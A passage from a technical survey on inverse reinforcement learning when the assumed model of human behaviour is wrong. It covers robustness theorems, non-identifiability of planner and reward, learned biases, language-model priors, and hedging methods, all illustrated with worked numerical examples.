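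Suppose instead that the learner assumes she is Boltzmann-rational and doesn't discount at all, and that it starts with even odds that finishing the paper is worth 4 points to her or nothing. If the paper is worth 4, working today and working tomorrow are almost equally good, so each day of waiting has a probability of about 1/2 under the model. If it is worth nothing, each day of waiting has a probability of 73 per cent at β = 1. After six days, the learner assigns a probability of 91 per cent to her not caring about the paper, or 98 per cent at β = 5. An assistant might reasonably take it off her calendar. Even when she hands the paper in, that probability is still above 85 per cent at β = 1 and at 62 per cent at β = 5, because eight days of waiting outweigh one day of work.

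A learner that allowed for procrastination would not become so confident, since people who care but procrastinate also wait. But the designer will always leave out some other habit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. It therefore matters how much harm a given error in the model does.

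### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a behaviour model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. Call the model that really describes the person g, and the learner's model f. If the true reward function is R*, a learner with unlimited data sees the policy g(R*) and settles on a reward function R_H that would produce the same policy under its own model:

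f(R_H) = g(R*)

When f and g differ, R_H may differ from R*. This does no harm if R_H and R* are equivalent for the designer's purposes. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Two reward functions meet the looser standard if they have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one if they rank all policies in the same order.

Suppose the park also has a gravel path, and the pavement, gravel and grass are worth 10, 9 and 0 to the walker. A learner that infers 10, 0 and 9 meets the looser standard, because the pavement is still the best route. But if workmen close the pavement, a robot using the inferred values will walk on the grass. The stricter standard rules out this inference, and it also covers policies that involve chance. Tossing a coin between the pavement and the grass is worth 5 on average, so the gravel is better than the coin toss if it is worth 9 but worse if it is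 worth 4.

Skalse and Abate call the model f robust to g if three conditions hold: every reward function the learner could settle on is equivalent to the true one, f would lead to an equivalent reward function if it were correct, and the person never does anything f rules out. They prove that any f meeting the second condition is robust to g exactly when the person acts as f predicts for someone with a different but equivalent reward function.

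They apply this rule to the three models that researchers use most. Two of them, perfect optimality and Boltzmann rationality, appeared in the park example. The third, maximum causal entropy, describes someone who wants reward but also gives some weight to keeping her actions, including later ones, unpredictable. Suppose one gate leads to a single path worth 1 point and another leads to ten paths worth 0.5 points each. Under this model, with a weight of 1, she takes the second gate 86 per cent of the time because it leads to more paths. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she takes it 38 per cent of the time.

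| The learner's model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole order right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None | None, and the order can be wrong even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if in every situation she sometimes takes each action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

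Of the three models, the Boltzmann model causes the smallest errors when it is wrong. Suppose the walker takes the pavement eight times in ten, and otherwise picks the gravel or the grass at random. A Boltzmann-rational person wouldn't behave this way, but a learner that assumes β = 1 still correctly infers that the pavement is best, by about 2.1 points. It also infers that the gravel and the grass are equally good, which is badly wrong. The error is therefore harmful only by the stricter standard.

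Some ordinary behaviour fails even the looser test. On each of the first eight days, writing the paper at once is the best action by a small margin, but the procrastinator never does it. The walker who keeps to the pavement out of habit also fails, because she never takes the route across the grass, even when the grass is fine and both routes are equally good.

### Does a more informative model have to be more fragile?

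The pragmatic robot in the park learns more from a teacher than the literal robot does, but makes worse mistakes when nobody is teaching. This might suggest that any model that extracts more information from behaviour is more fragile.

Skalse and Abate prove a lemma about models that, when correct, lead the learner to a reward function equivalent to the true one. No error in such a model is harmless if and only if the model predicts the same behaviour for all equivalent reward functions. If it instead predicts different behaviour for two equivalent reward functions, the person could behave under each one as the model expects her to behave under the other. The learner would then mistake one for the other, which is harmless because they are equivalent.

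The lemma doesn't support a general trade-off between informativeness and robustness, and to some extent it suggests the opposite. The Boltzmann model is less ambiguous than the optimality model. Under the Boltzmann model, how often someone takes her second-best route is evidence of how much she likes it, whereas a perfect optimiser never takes that route. Yet the Boltzmann model is also more robust for finding the best policy, because the extra details it captures aren't needed for this purpose and can be wrong without doing harm. If the designer wants the full ranking of policies, those details matter, and only an error in β remains harmless. The trade-off is therefore between how much the designer asks of the inferred reward and how much error the model can tolerate.

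The lemma is also of little use for comparing literal and pragmatic learners, because it assumes unlimited data, and the choice between them matters most after only a few observations. It also doesn't guarantee that people actually make the harmless error, since hardly anyone swaps the behaviours that go with two different sets of wants.

### A wrong discount rate

In most models of planning, each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount rate between 0 and 1. Suppose someone can have 1 point now or a prize five steps away. With a discount rate of 0.9, the prize keeps 0.9⁵ = 0.59 of its value, so she will choose it if it is worth more than 1.69 points. With a rate of 0.5, it keeps only 1/32, so it has to be worth more than 32 points.

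If she values the prize at 10 points and her rate is 0.5, she takes the single point. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.9 infers that she values the prize at less than 1.69 points. Later it chooses on her behalf between the prize and 2 points, both available immediately. It takes the 2 points, which leaves her 8 points worse off than if it had chosen the prize.

That is a large error in the rate, but Skalse and Abate prove that any error, however small, removes the guarantee that the learner will find the right optimal policies in an environment where actions affect what happens next. This holds for all three standard models, and for any other model that is unaffected by potential shaping, which adds rewards that cancel out over time.

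For example, imagine a room that gives a person 900 points when she enters and takes away 1,000 when she leaves one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 900 at the moment of entry, so the two rewards cancel and she behaves exactly as she would without them. A learner that assumes this factor can't infer whether they are part of her reward function. But if her factor is actually 0.89, the loss counts as only 890 and entering the room gains her 10 points, so these rewards could determine what she should do. A smaller error in the factor doesn't remove the problem, because at 0.899, rewards ten times as large leave the same gain of 10 points.

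The same thing happens if the learner is slightly wrong about the probability of each outcome. Adding 1,000 points to the reward when a coin lands heads and subtracting 1,000 when it lands tails doesn't change the average reward if the coin is fair, but raises it by 20 points if the coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time.

Few people want anything like this, and a designer could leave such reward functions out. Skalse and Abate agree that this can remove the problem. For instance, if only one kind of move ever earns a reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policies are optimal. But the designer then has to be sure that the true reward function is still among the candidates. They also thought a nearly correct discount rate would presumably lead to similar, if not identical, policies, but left this to later work.

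### Measuring the size of the error

Skalse and Abate (2024) returned to the question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* and found that the expectation was wrong. They replaced the yes-or-no test of equivalence with a distance between reward functions. Simply comparing the numbers doesn't work, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers greatly without changing what the person prefers. A penalty of 0.001 and a bonus of 0.001, on the other hand, are numerically close but have opposite effects.

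The measure, called a STARC metric, first removes the parts of each reward function that cancel out. It then scales what is left to a length of 1, so that only the direction matters, and takes half the straight-line distance between the two results. A distance of 0 means the reward functions rank all policies the same way, and the distance reaches its maximum of 1 when the two results point in opposite directions.

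By this measure, a learner with a wrong discount rate or wrong outcome probabilities can't guarantee an error below 0.5, however slight the mistake. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions this far apart as nearly at right angles, but their formula gives an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle would give a distance of 0.71. An error of 0.5 is still very large. They note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely, so a designer is unlikely to get the rate exactly right. A wrong β causes no error on this measure.

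They also prove that two reward functions can be as different as possible and still produce nearly the same behaviour. This is true of any model whose predictions change smoothly with the reward function, including the Boltzmann model. In the park example with β = 1, a walker who loses 0.01 points by crossing the grass takes the pavement 50.25 per cent of the time, while one who gains 0.01 points takes it 49.75 per cent of the time. The two walkers have opposite preferences, but a learner would need tens of thousands of crossings to reliably detect the difference of half a percentage point.

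The STARC distance overstates the harm from this particular mistake, since the walker would lose only 0.01 points if a robot chose the wrong route. But the learner can't assume the loss would be small. If the walker is very careless, with β = 0.01, a penalty or bonus of a whole point would produce the same frequencies.

Skalse and Abate conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences in realistic situations may be prohibitively difficult. They advise designers to use IRL cautiously and to examine the rewards it infers. They are concerned with learning what people want. A designer who only wants a machine to copy how someone performs a task may not mind if the inferred reward is wrong, as long as it produces the right behaviour.

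### When the error stays in proportion

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it also begins with a worst case. In its example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. She likes low numbers if her preference parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The learner assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, which is true except when θ is below 0.001. She is then about a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick from a tiny interval around the number 1.

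The learner sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1, when it is near 0. The learner's model can be almost perfect outside this interval, and the interval can be very narrow. Hong and colleagues prove that a person like this exists for any set of observations and any assumed model, if she chooses from a continuous range of actions. The squared error in the inferred parameters is then more than half of its largest possible value.

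They don't expect to meet such a person. The proof puts her quirk at exactly the actions the learner happens to see, and those actions are unrepresentative of her behaviour. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she picks from it less than once in a thousand choices, so a learner that watched her for longer would mostly see her pick other numbers.

For better-behaved people, Hong and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

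average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how much worse the learner's model predicts her actions than her own policy would. It is zero if the model is perfect, and it is averaged over the situations she actually gets into. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, to bend downwards everywhere by at least c. Roughly, an action that has become less likely as θ rises can't become more likely again as θ rises further. For example, if θ is how good chocolate is, someone who already prefers chocolate shouldn't become more likely to choose vanilla as θ rises.

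The condition is plausible, but it can fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The value of c also matters a great deal, as the park example shows. If the grass is off limits, θ is the penalty for crossing it, and its true value is 1. At β = 1, the learner's model predicts that the walker takes the pavement 73 per cent of the time. She actually takes it 80 per cent of the time, which gives a divergence of about 0.013.

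If the penalty must be between 0 and 2, c is about 0.105 and the squared error can be at most 0.24. The learner's estimate should therefore be within about 0.5 of the true penalty, and with plenty of data it is, at 1.39. If the penalty could be anything up to 10, c is so close to zero that the limit on the squared error rises above 500. This limit is useless because the squared error can't exceed 100 anyway, but the inference is no worse, since the learner still infers 1.39.

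Skalse and Abate criticise this result because it measures the distance between parameters, assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, and leaves open how often log-concavity holds. The choice of distance also matters in the walker example. The walker differs from the learner's model only in her β, so the STARC distance between her real penalty and the inferred one is zero.

Hong and colleagues also derive limits for particular biases. For someone who discounts the future too steeply, the divergence is at most

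2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the rate) / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and actual discount rates. The limit shrinks steadily to zero as the two rates approach each other, but it can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 500, compared with a divergence of 0.013 in the park. For practical purposes, then, experiments are better evidence than the formula.

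### Tests with simulated and real demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested the idea on three grids, each 8 squares by 4. The demonstrator could go past squares of lava to a distant goal worth 3 points, or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Three in ten of her moves went in a direction she hadn't chosen. The learner had to infer what the goal was worth, given 64 candidate values between 1 and 4.

In one set of tests by Hong and colleagues, the demonstrator underestimated her chance of slipping, so she headed for the goal even when stopping early was more sensible. In another, she was short-sighted and preferred the nearer square. In both cases, the learner assumed that she knew the odds and discounted correctly. As each bias grew stronger, the error in the inferred value grew, but less than in proportion to the divergence, and small divergences never caused large errors.

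They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations of a simulated pilot. Some pilots misjudged the power of the engines, and others hadn't finished learning to fly.

Ten people then played a simplified version. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed they flew well would infer the wrong position for the pad. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the ten players' combined flights and used it as the demonstrator. The learner's model of the demonstrator initially assumed near-perfect flying. As they mixed more of the imitated human policy into that model, the inferred position became steadily more accurate.

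This test is encouraging but fairly easy to pass. The learner's model improved because the researchers mixed the right answer into it, so it had to be accurate by the end. The test shows that nothing went badly wrong along the way. Progress may be less smooth when a researcher improves a model by adding one psychological bias at a time. The demonstrator was also a blend of ten players, which may have evened out individual quirks.

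Experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, provide some evidence for the more realistic kind of improvement. The experiments used a range of biases from psychology. Wrong behaviour models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

### How both results can be true

The pessimistic theorems show that a slightly wrong behaviour model can fail badly if the candidates include every possible reward function, because there is then always something like the room with the huge payments. Hong and colleagues studied how the error grows for one true reward function, in a family where the data single out the best candidate. In their experiments the learner had to infer only one number, the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so the candidates never included payments that cancel out. A designer who already knows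 a good deal about what people might want can therefore get by with a rougher behaviour model than one who has to consider every possible reward function.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also limits the candidates, by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It lets the learner choose the environments in which the person demonstrates the task. Earlier work had found that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to remove the ambiguity, since rewards that cancel out in one may not in the other. The paper gives guarantees for how well a robot will perform with the inferred reward in a range of environments. These guarantees still hold if the person doesn't behave as the learner assumes, for example because β is wrong, but with an extra loss proportional to how far her behaviour falls short of optimal.

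An error in the inferred reward can be proportionate to the error in the behaviour model and still be large. The learner that watched the procrastinator expected someone who cared about the paper to start work on any given day with a probability of about 1/2, but she didn't start for eight days. The divergence was about 0.69 a day, more than 50 times that for the careful walker. Because its model of her behaviour was badly wrong, the learner made a large error about what she wanted, even though her reward function wasn't unusual. Common habits such as procrastination can differ greatly from what the standard models predict.

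The harm also depends on where the robot is used next. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward itself because they can't limit the loss in performance without knowing the environment where the robot will use that reward. In some environments, a small difference between the inferred reward and the true one causes a large loss. For example, a robot that has wrongly inferred that gravel and grass are equally good will make no mistakes in a park while the pavement is open, but may choose the worse surface when the pavement is closed.

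## Whether the behaviour model can be learned from data

A learner that modelled the procrastinator as Boltzmann-rational inferred that she didn't care about her paper. It might have avoided this mistake if it could have learned from her behaviour that she procrastinates, without a designer having to anticipate it. But the learner would then have to infer both what she wants and how she turns her wants into actions, and it observes only their combined effect.

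### Three explanations of the same walk

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second unknown a planner. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's rationality, biases and habits. Their argument starts by giving the learner everything it could ever observe. It already knows the person's whole policy π and only has to split this into a planner and a reward function:

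p(R) = π

Every pair that satisfies the equation predicts her behaviour perfectly, so observing her further cannot distinguish between them. Here are three such pairs for a walker who always takes the pavement.

| Planner | Reward for pavement | Reward for grass | What a robot would do with these rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best route | 1 | 0 | Keep to the pavement |
| Always picks the worst route | −1 | 0 | Walk on the grass |
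| Takes the pavement out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either |

Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because each one can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and returns the policy the person actually follows. Watching her in different environments doesn't resolve this ambiguity, though it often resolves the ambiguity from rewards that cancel out. Someone who picks the worst option by the reversed rewards will behave in every environment like someone who picks the best option by the original ones.

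A robot can't protect itself by acting cautiously either. Suppose each route could be worth anything from −1 to 1. A robot that picks the wrong route could lose up to 2 points, and one that tosses a coin between the routes could still lose 1 point on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever a robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

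### Why simpler explanations don't help

A walker who always picks the worst route by her own standards is a strange hypothesis, and scientists usually discard strange hypotheses in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Their argument has three steps:

1. A program that produces the true pair can also produce the person's policy. It needs only a short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward function.
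2. A program that produces the policy can produce each contrived pair with a few more short instructions. For example, it can award 1 point for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, then add a planner that picks the action with the most points.
3. The contrived pairs therefore can't be much longer than the true one. If the true pair takes a million bits and each instruction about a hundred, a contrived pair takes at most a few hundred bits more than a million.

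The contrived pairs may also be much shorter than the true pair, which has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from this that the true pair contains a great deal of information that isn't in the policy, but they offer this part of their argument only as a conjecture.

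The problem of reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Even a small difference in length could matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. But which version is shorter depends on the programming language, and the shorter version isn't guaranteed to be the right one.

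Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If only the reward function has to be simple, the simplest explanation is the one with no rewards. If only the planner has to be simple, the simplest explanation can be one that rewards whatever the person does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex excludes all three contrived pairs but allows mixtures of them.

Opposite rewards can also explain the same behaviour when the planners are ordinary. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident play that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact opposites, but she calls in both cases. Most people would work out which reward she has by watching what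 she does when she knows Bob's cards, but that already relies on assumptions about how people behave.

### Someone has to say what counts as a mistake

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2015 in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner had to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open.

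If an assistant only needs to perform a task as well as she does, it can copy her behaviour. The reason to infer her goals is to do better than she would, which requires knowing which parts of her behaviour to discard. A perfect model of the procrastinator predicts that she will write her paper on day nine, but it doesn't show whether the eight days of waiting are a mistake the assistant should help her avoid or a preference it should respect. Neither more data nor a test of predictive accuracy can settle this, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

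Christiano doubts that a model of people's mistakes would be easier to write down than a complete model of their behaviour. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but he doesn't expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

Both arguments show that a learner needs at least one assumption that doesn't come from behaviour. They leave open how strong that assumption must be, and they don't rule out learning about people's biases.

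### Learning biases with a neural network

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two sets of assumptions. In both, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough on its own, because the same behaviour also fits someone with the opposite rewards who consistently picks the worst option. So they also assumed either that the learner knows the person's rewards on some tasks, or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

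The planner was a neural network that took a map and a set of rewards and returned the probability of each move. Training could either adjust the network to match a demonstrator whose rewards were known, or keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the predicted moves matched the observed ones. When some rewards were known, the learner first trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the hidden rewards in another 1,000. When no rewards were known, the learner started with a network trained on simulated perfect planners, inferred rewards for all 8,000 demonstrations, and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

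The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned perfectly, two were hyperbolic discounters, one was short-sighted, and two overestimated or underestimated how reliably their moves would work. The other six were versions of these that chose partly at random. The score was the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards.

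| Model of the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 67% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Network that learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Network that started near-optimal and then adapted | 86% |
| Network that adapted without that start | 3% |
| Exact planner for near-optimal behaviour, with no learning | 72% |

Learning the planner helped, but using a network lowered the score. With the perfect demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98 per cent and the network that had learned from known rewards scored 87. The averages support a weaker conclusion than that of Shah and colleagues, who say this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning about biases. The exact planner beat both learned networks on all six demonstrators without random choices, five of which were biased. But it scored below 9 per cent on two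 of the noisy demonstrators, which brought its average down to 72. In these tests, allowing for random mistakes mattered more than identifying the particular bias.

The 3 per cent is an example of the impossibility result in practice. The network that adapted without a near-optimal start inferred almost worthless rewards, yet it predicted the perfect demonstrator's moves on new maps 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the network that had that start. Milli and Dragan's distinction between predictive and inferential accuracy therefore applies beyond small constructed examples.

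### When the kind of bias is known

A designer can also assume the kind of bias and leave only its strength uncertain. For example, *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, assumes that people plan a little, act and then plan again, so even a failed attempt can reveal the goal. Chan and colleagues studied how much it helps to know the kind of bias. They took the standard equation for planning, in which the value of a situation is the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and changed one part at a time. For example, changing the probabilities gives an optimist or a pessimist, and cutting off later rewards gives a short-sighted person.

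They simulated people with eight such biases in 20 small random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. Every bias except one, a distorted sense of gains and losses, had some strength at which the person's behaviour revealed more about her rewards than perfect behaviour did. To gain this extra information, a learner needed the right model of her behaviour and enough observations.

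The effect was large in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. The learner typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50 per cent when the driver planned three steps ahead, but only 25 per cent, the same as guessing, when she planned seven. This is because a driver who plans that far ahead merges in much the same way whichever reward function she has.

Random mistakes can be informative for a similar reason. A perfect planner never crosses forbidden grass, whether the penalty is 1, 2 or 3 points. A Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 crosses it 27, 12 or 5 per cent of the time respectively, so a learner can estimate the penalty by watching her for long enough. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases Boltzmann-rational behaviour fully reveals the reward, even though perfect behaviour reveals nothing about it. However, the proof assumes that the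 learner knows the exact probability of every action.

These benefits depend on having the right model of behaviour. When the learner assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one grid, a short-sighted person went to a small reward nearby because she couldn't see a larger one further away. The learner inferred that the far reward couldn't be much better.

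An approximate model was often enough. A learner given the kind of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that modelled the wrong form of short-sightedness also did better. The designer may therefore not need a complete theory of human psychology, but she still has to specify the kind of bias.

All of this evidence comes from simulated people because, as Chan and colleagues explain, checking a learner's inferences about real people requires knowing what those people really want. Finding that out depends on assumptions about their biases, and if the assumptions are wrong, the test will be wrong too.

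### Tasks where the rewards are known

If the learner already knows a person's rewards, it only has to infer the behaviour model. For example, if someone earns money for reaching a goal and heads for whichever goal pays more, the learner can reject the explanations that she wants to lose or acts only from habit. It couldn't have ruled these out from her behaviour alone.

A learner can apply its model of how a person plans to other tasks only if it assumes that she plans the same way on them. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases for different tasks. The "known" rewards are also partly a matter of judgement. A participant who earns points in an experiment may also want to finish quickly, and a learner that doesn't account for this will treat her hurry as a bias.

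In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) used known rewards to infer what drivers fail to notice. In their model, a driver plans with a simplified picture of the road that contains only some of its objects. She tends to include whatever matters most for the trip, but habit also affects her attention. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may overlook ice.

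Researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to infer those habits from 125 trips each. A tendency to ignore traffic cones, which carried a 10-point penalty if hit, was easier to detect than a tendency to ignore parked cars, which carried a 100-point penalty. Because of the larger penalty, the simulated drivers usually noticed parked cars despite their tendency to ignore them, so the more dangerous bias left less evidence in their behaviour.

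### Asking people what they want

The procrastinator could tell the assistant that she wants to finish the paper but keeps putting it off. The assistant could then distinguish her goal from her failure to pursue it, which it could not do from her eight days of waiting.

But her statement is also behaviour, and a learner could explain it by supposing she always says the opposite of what she wants. To use the statement, the learner has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people's accounts of their own values can change with trivial things such as the order of the questions. Still, in everyday tasks, believing someone who says she wants to finish her paper requires a much weaker assumption than believing she never procrastinates.

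Robotics researchers have used statements mainly to find out which features of a task matter. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with spoken or written instructions, using a language model to help interpret them. It needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that used language. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot asks for new demonstrations in which the person pays attention to features the first ones left unclear. The learner then assumes a higher β for those features in the new demonstrations, while the underlying reward function stays the same. A careless first demonstration therefore counts as weak evidence about a feature, not proof that the person doesn't care about it.

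### What language models assume about people

People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that people can't have learned to do this from behaviour alone, so they must share some assumptions about what people want and what counts as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they may have absorbed many of these assumptions.

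One way to use this is to have a language model generate the explanations. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generates possible preferences for a person and predicts how she would act under each, and Bayes' rule then updates the probabilities. Both the candidates and the behaviour model come from the language model, which is unlikely to predict that a diner always walks to the restaurant she likes least.

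In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate such assumptions are by asking language models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems with two gambles each. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave less rational answers, which were closer to what people had done.

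In a second test, GPT-4o instead inferred someone's preferences from her choices, and its conclusions had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human observers. People also tend to assume that others are rational when interpreting their behaviour, so the model seems to have learned how people interpret each other rather than how they act. That is enough to reject the idea that someone wants the opposite of what she pursues, but it helps less with systematic mistakes, because a model that agrees with human observers can be wrong in the same way they are.

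The models in that study are now old, and evidence on newer ones is mixed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often rational ones to questions about beliefs. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering were consistently more rational than models that don't. According to *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models can show a seemingly human tendency for a different reason than people do, in this case because they overweight recent events. These experiments tested the models' own choices, which are only indirect evidence of how they would interpret someone else's.

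A language model can also look for mistakes directly. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a language model sees a question, two answers and the one a person preferred, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The learner then sets β for that choice:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

Here t is the probability of bias around which β falls, and k determines how sharply it falls. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 10 per cent probability of bias gets a β of 0.98, while one with a 90 per cent probability gets 0.02 and has almost no effect on the inferred reward. Models trained with this method preferred biased answers less often, even when three quarters of the simulated preferences were biased.

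However, the researchers had to correct some of the language model's judgements before using them. For some biases, the model systematically picked the wrong answer as the biased one, so they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse its judgements. The labels showed which direction counted as a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour can't provide this kind of information. The researchers had these labels because the test questions had answers they could treat as correct, but there is no such answer key for whether a person should start her paper on day one.

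## Ways to hedge between interpretations

A learner that cannot tell which model of a person's behaviour is right can spread its belief over several models, give each observation less weight, or rely on a weaker assumption about her. It can also act cautiously or ask her. All of these options keep some of the information in her behaviour, but each has drawbacks.

### Mixing the models

Suppose the robot in the park thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the walker is teaching, in which case she always crosses the grass when it is fine. Otherwise she is literal and takes each route half the time. If the grass is fine, the probability that she takes the pavement is

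0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2

If the grass is off limits, she always takes the pavement. If it is allowed, she takes the pavement with probability 0.2. Starting from an even prior, seeing her take the pavement once raises the probability of "off limits" to 1 / (1 + 0.2) = 5/6. This is higher than the literal robot's 2/3 but lower than the pragmatic robot's 1.

The table compares the three robots using the same squared loss as before. If 60 per cent of walkers actually teach, the literal and pragmatic robots do equally well, and the mixture does better than both.

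| Robot | Loss with a teacher | Loss with a literal walker | Average if 60 per cent teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1/18 | 1/6 | 1/10 |
| Pragmatic | 0 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| Mixture | 1/72 | 3/16 | 1/12 |

The mixture is never the best robot for a particular walker, but its regret is at most 1/48, compared with 1/18 for the literal robot and 1/12 for the pragmatic one. The weight doesn't have to be exact, since a robot that assumes 60 per cent are teachers beats both of the others if the true share is between 1/3 and 9/11.

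A mixture only protects against misreading the kinds of behaviour it models. If the walker keeps to the pavement out of habit, this robot loses 0.36 on average, which is worse than the literal robot's 0.28 and the 0.25 it would lose by not watching her at all. The designer could give habit a probability of 10 per cent and shrink the other two in proportion. However many times the robot then saw her on the pavement, its probability for "off limits" would never rise above 10/11, because habit would explain her choice equally well whether or not the grass was off limits. That prevents false certainty, but the robot can never be sure even when the grass really is off limits. A mixture can also fit people better without improving the inference, as Milli and Dragan found with the tile demonstrations.

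### Giving each observation less weight

A lower β makes the learner treat each choice as more likely to be a mistake, so its beliefs change less. The next table shows the robot's average loss after one crossing, when the walker loses 1 point for walking on forbidden grass.

| | Careful walker (β = 5) | Careless walker (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes β = 5 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Robot assumes β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
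| Robot learns nothing from her | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The robot loses some information if it underestimates how careful the careful walker is. Overestimating how careful the careless walker is turns out worse than ignoring her, because the robot then treats a stray step onto the grass as near proof that walking there is fine.

This is consistent with the theorem that a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies intact. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a learner that can freely rescale the reward, but this robot has seen only one crossing and can't freely rescale because it has only two candidates. A prior that favours penalties of a certain size also restricts rescaling, though less strictly.

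Rescaling also fails when the learner combines several kinds of feedback, because people can be careful in one and careless in another. Suppose the walker has β = 0.1 when she demonstrates a route and β = 10 when she answers a question. The grass is off limits. She wanders onto it, but when asked afterwards which route she prefers, she picks the pavement. A robot that uses β = 1 for both gives "off limits" a probability of 44 per cent, so it favours walking on the grass. With the correct β for each, the probability is 66 per cent. Multiplying every reward by the same number can't fix this, because the robot needs to give more weight to her answer and less to her walking.

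Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with these two levels, and with β = 1 for stopping a robot partway through a task. They proposed measuring β separately for each kind of feedback. The learner first gives the person a reward function to pursue, then finds the β that makes her behaviour most probable. In the simulations, this calibration used four known reward functions, with five pieces of feedback on each. The learner then used five more pieces of feedback to infer an unknown reward function from among 1,000 candidates. When the simulated person was very careless, the learner with a fitted β did much better than one with β fixed at 1, and almost as well as one given the true value.

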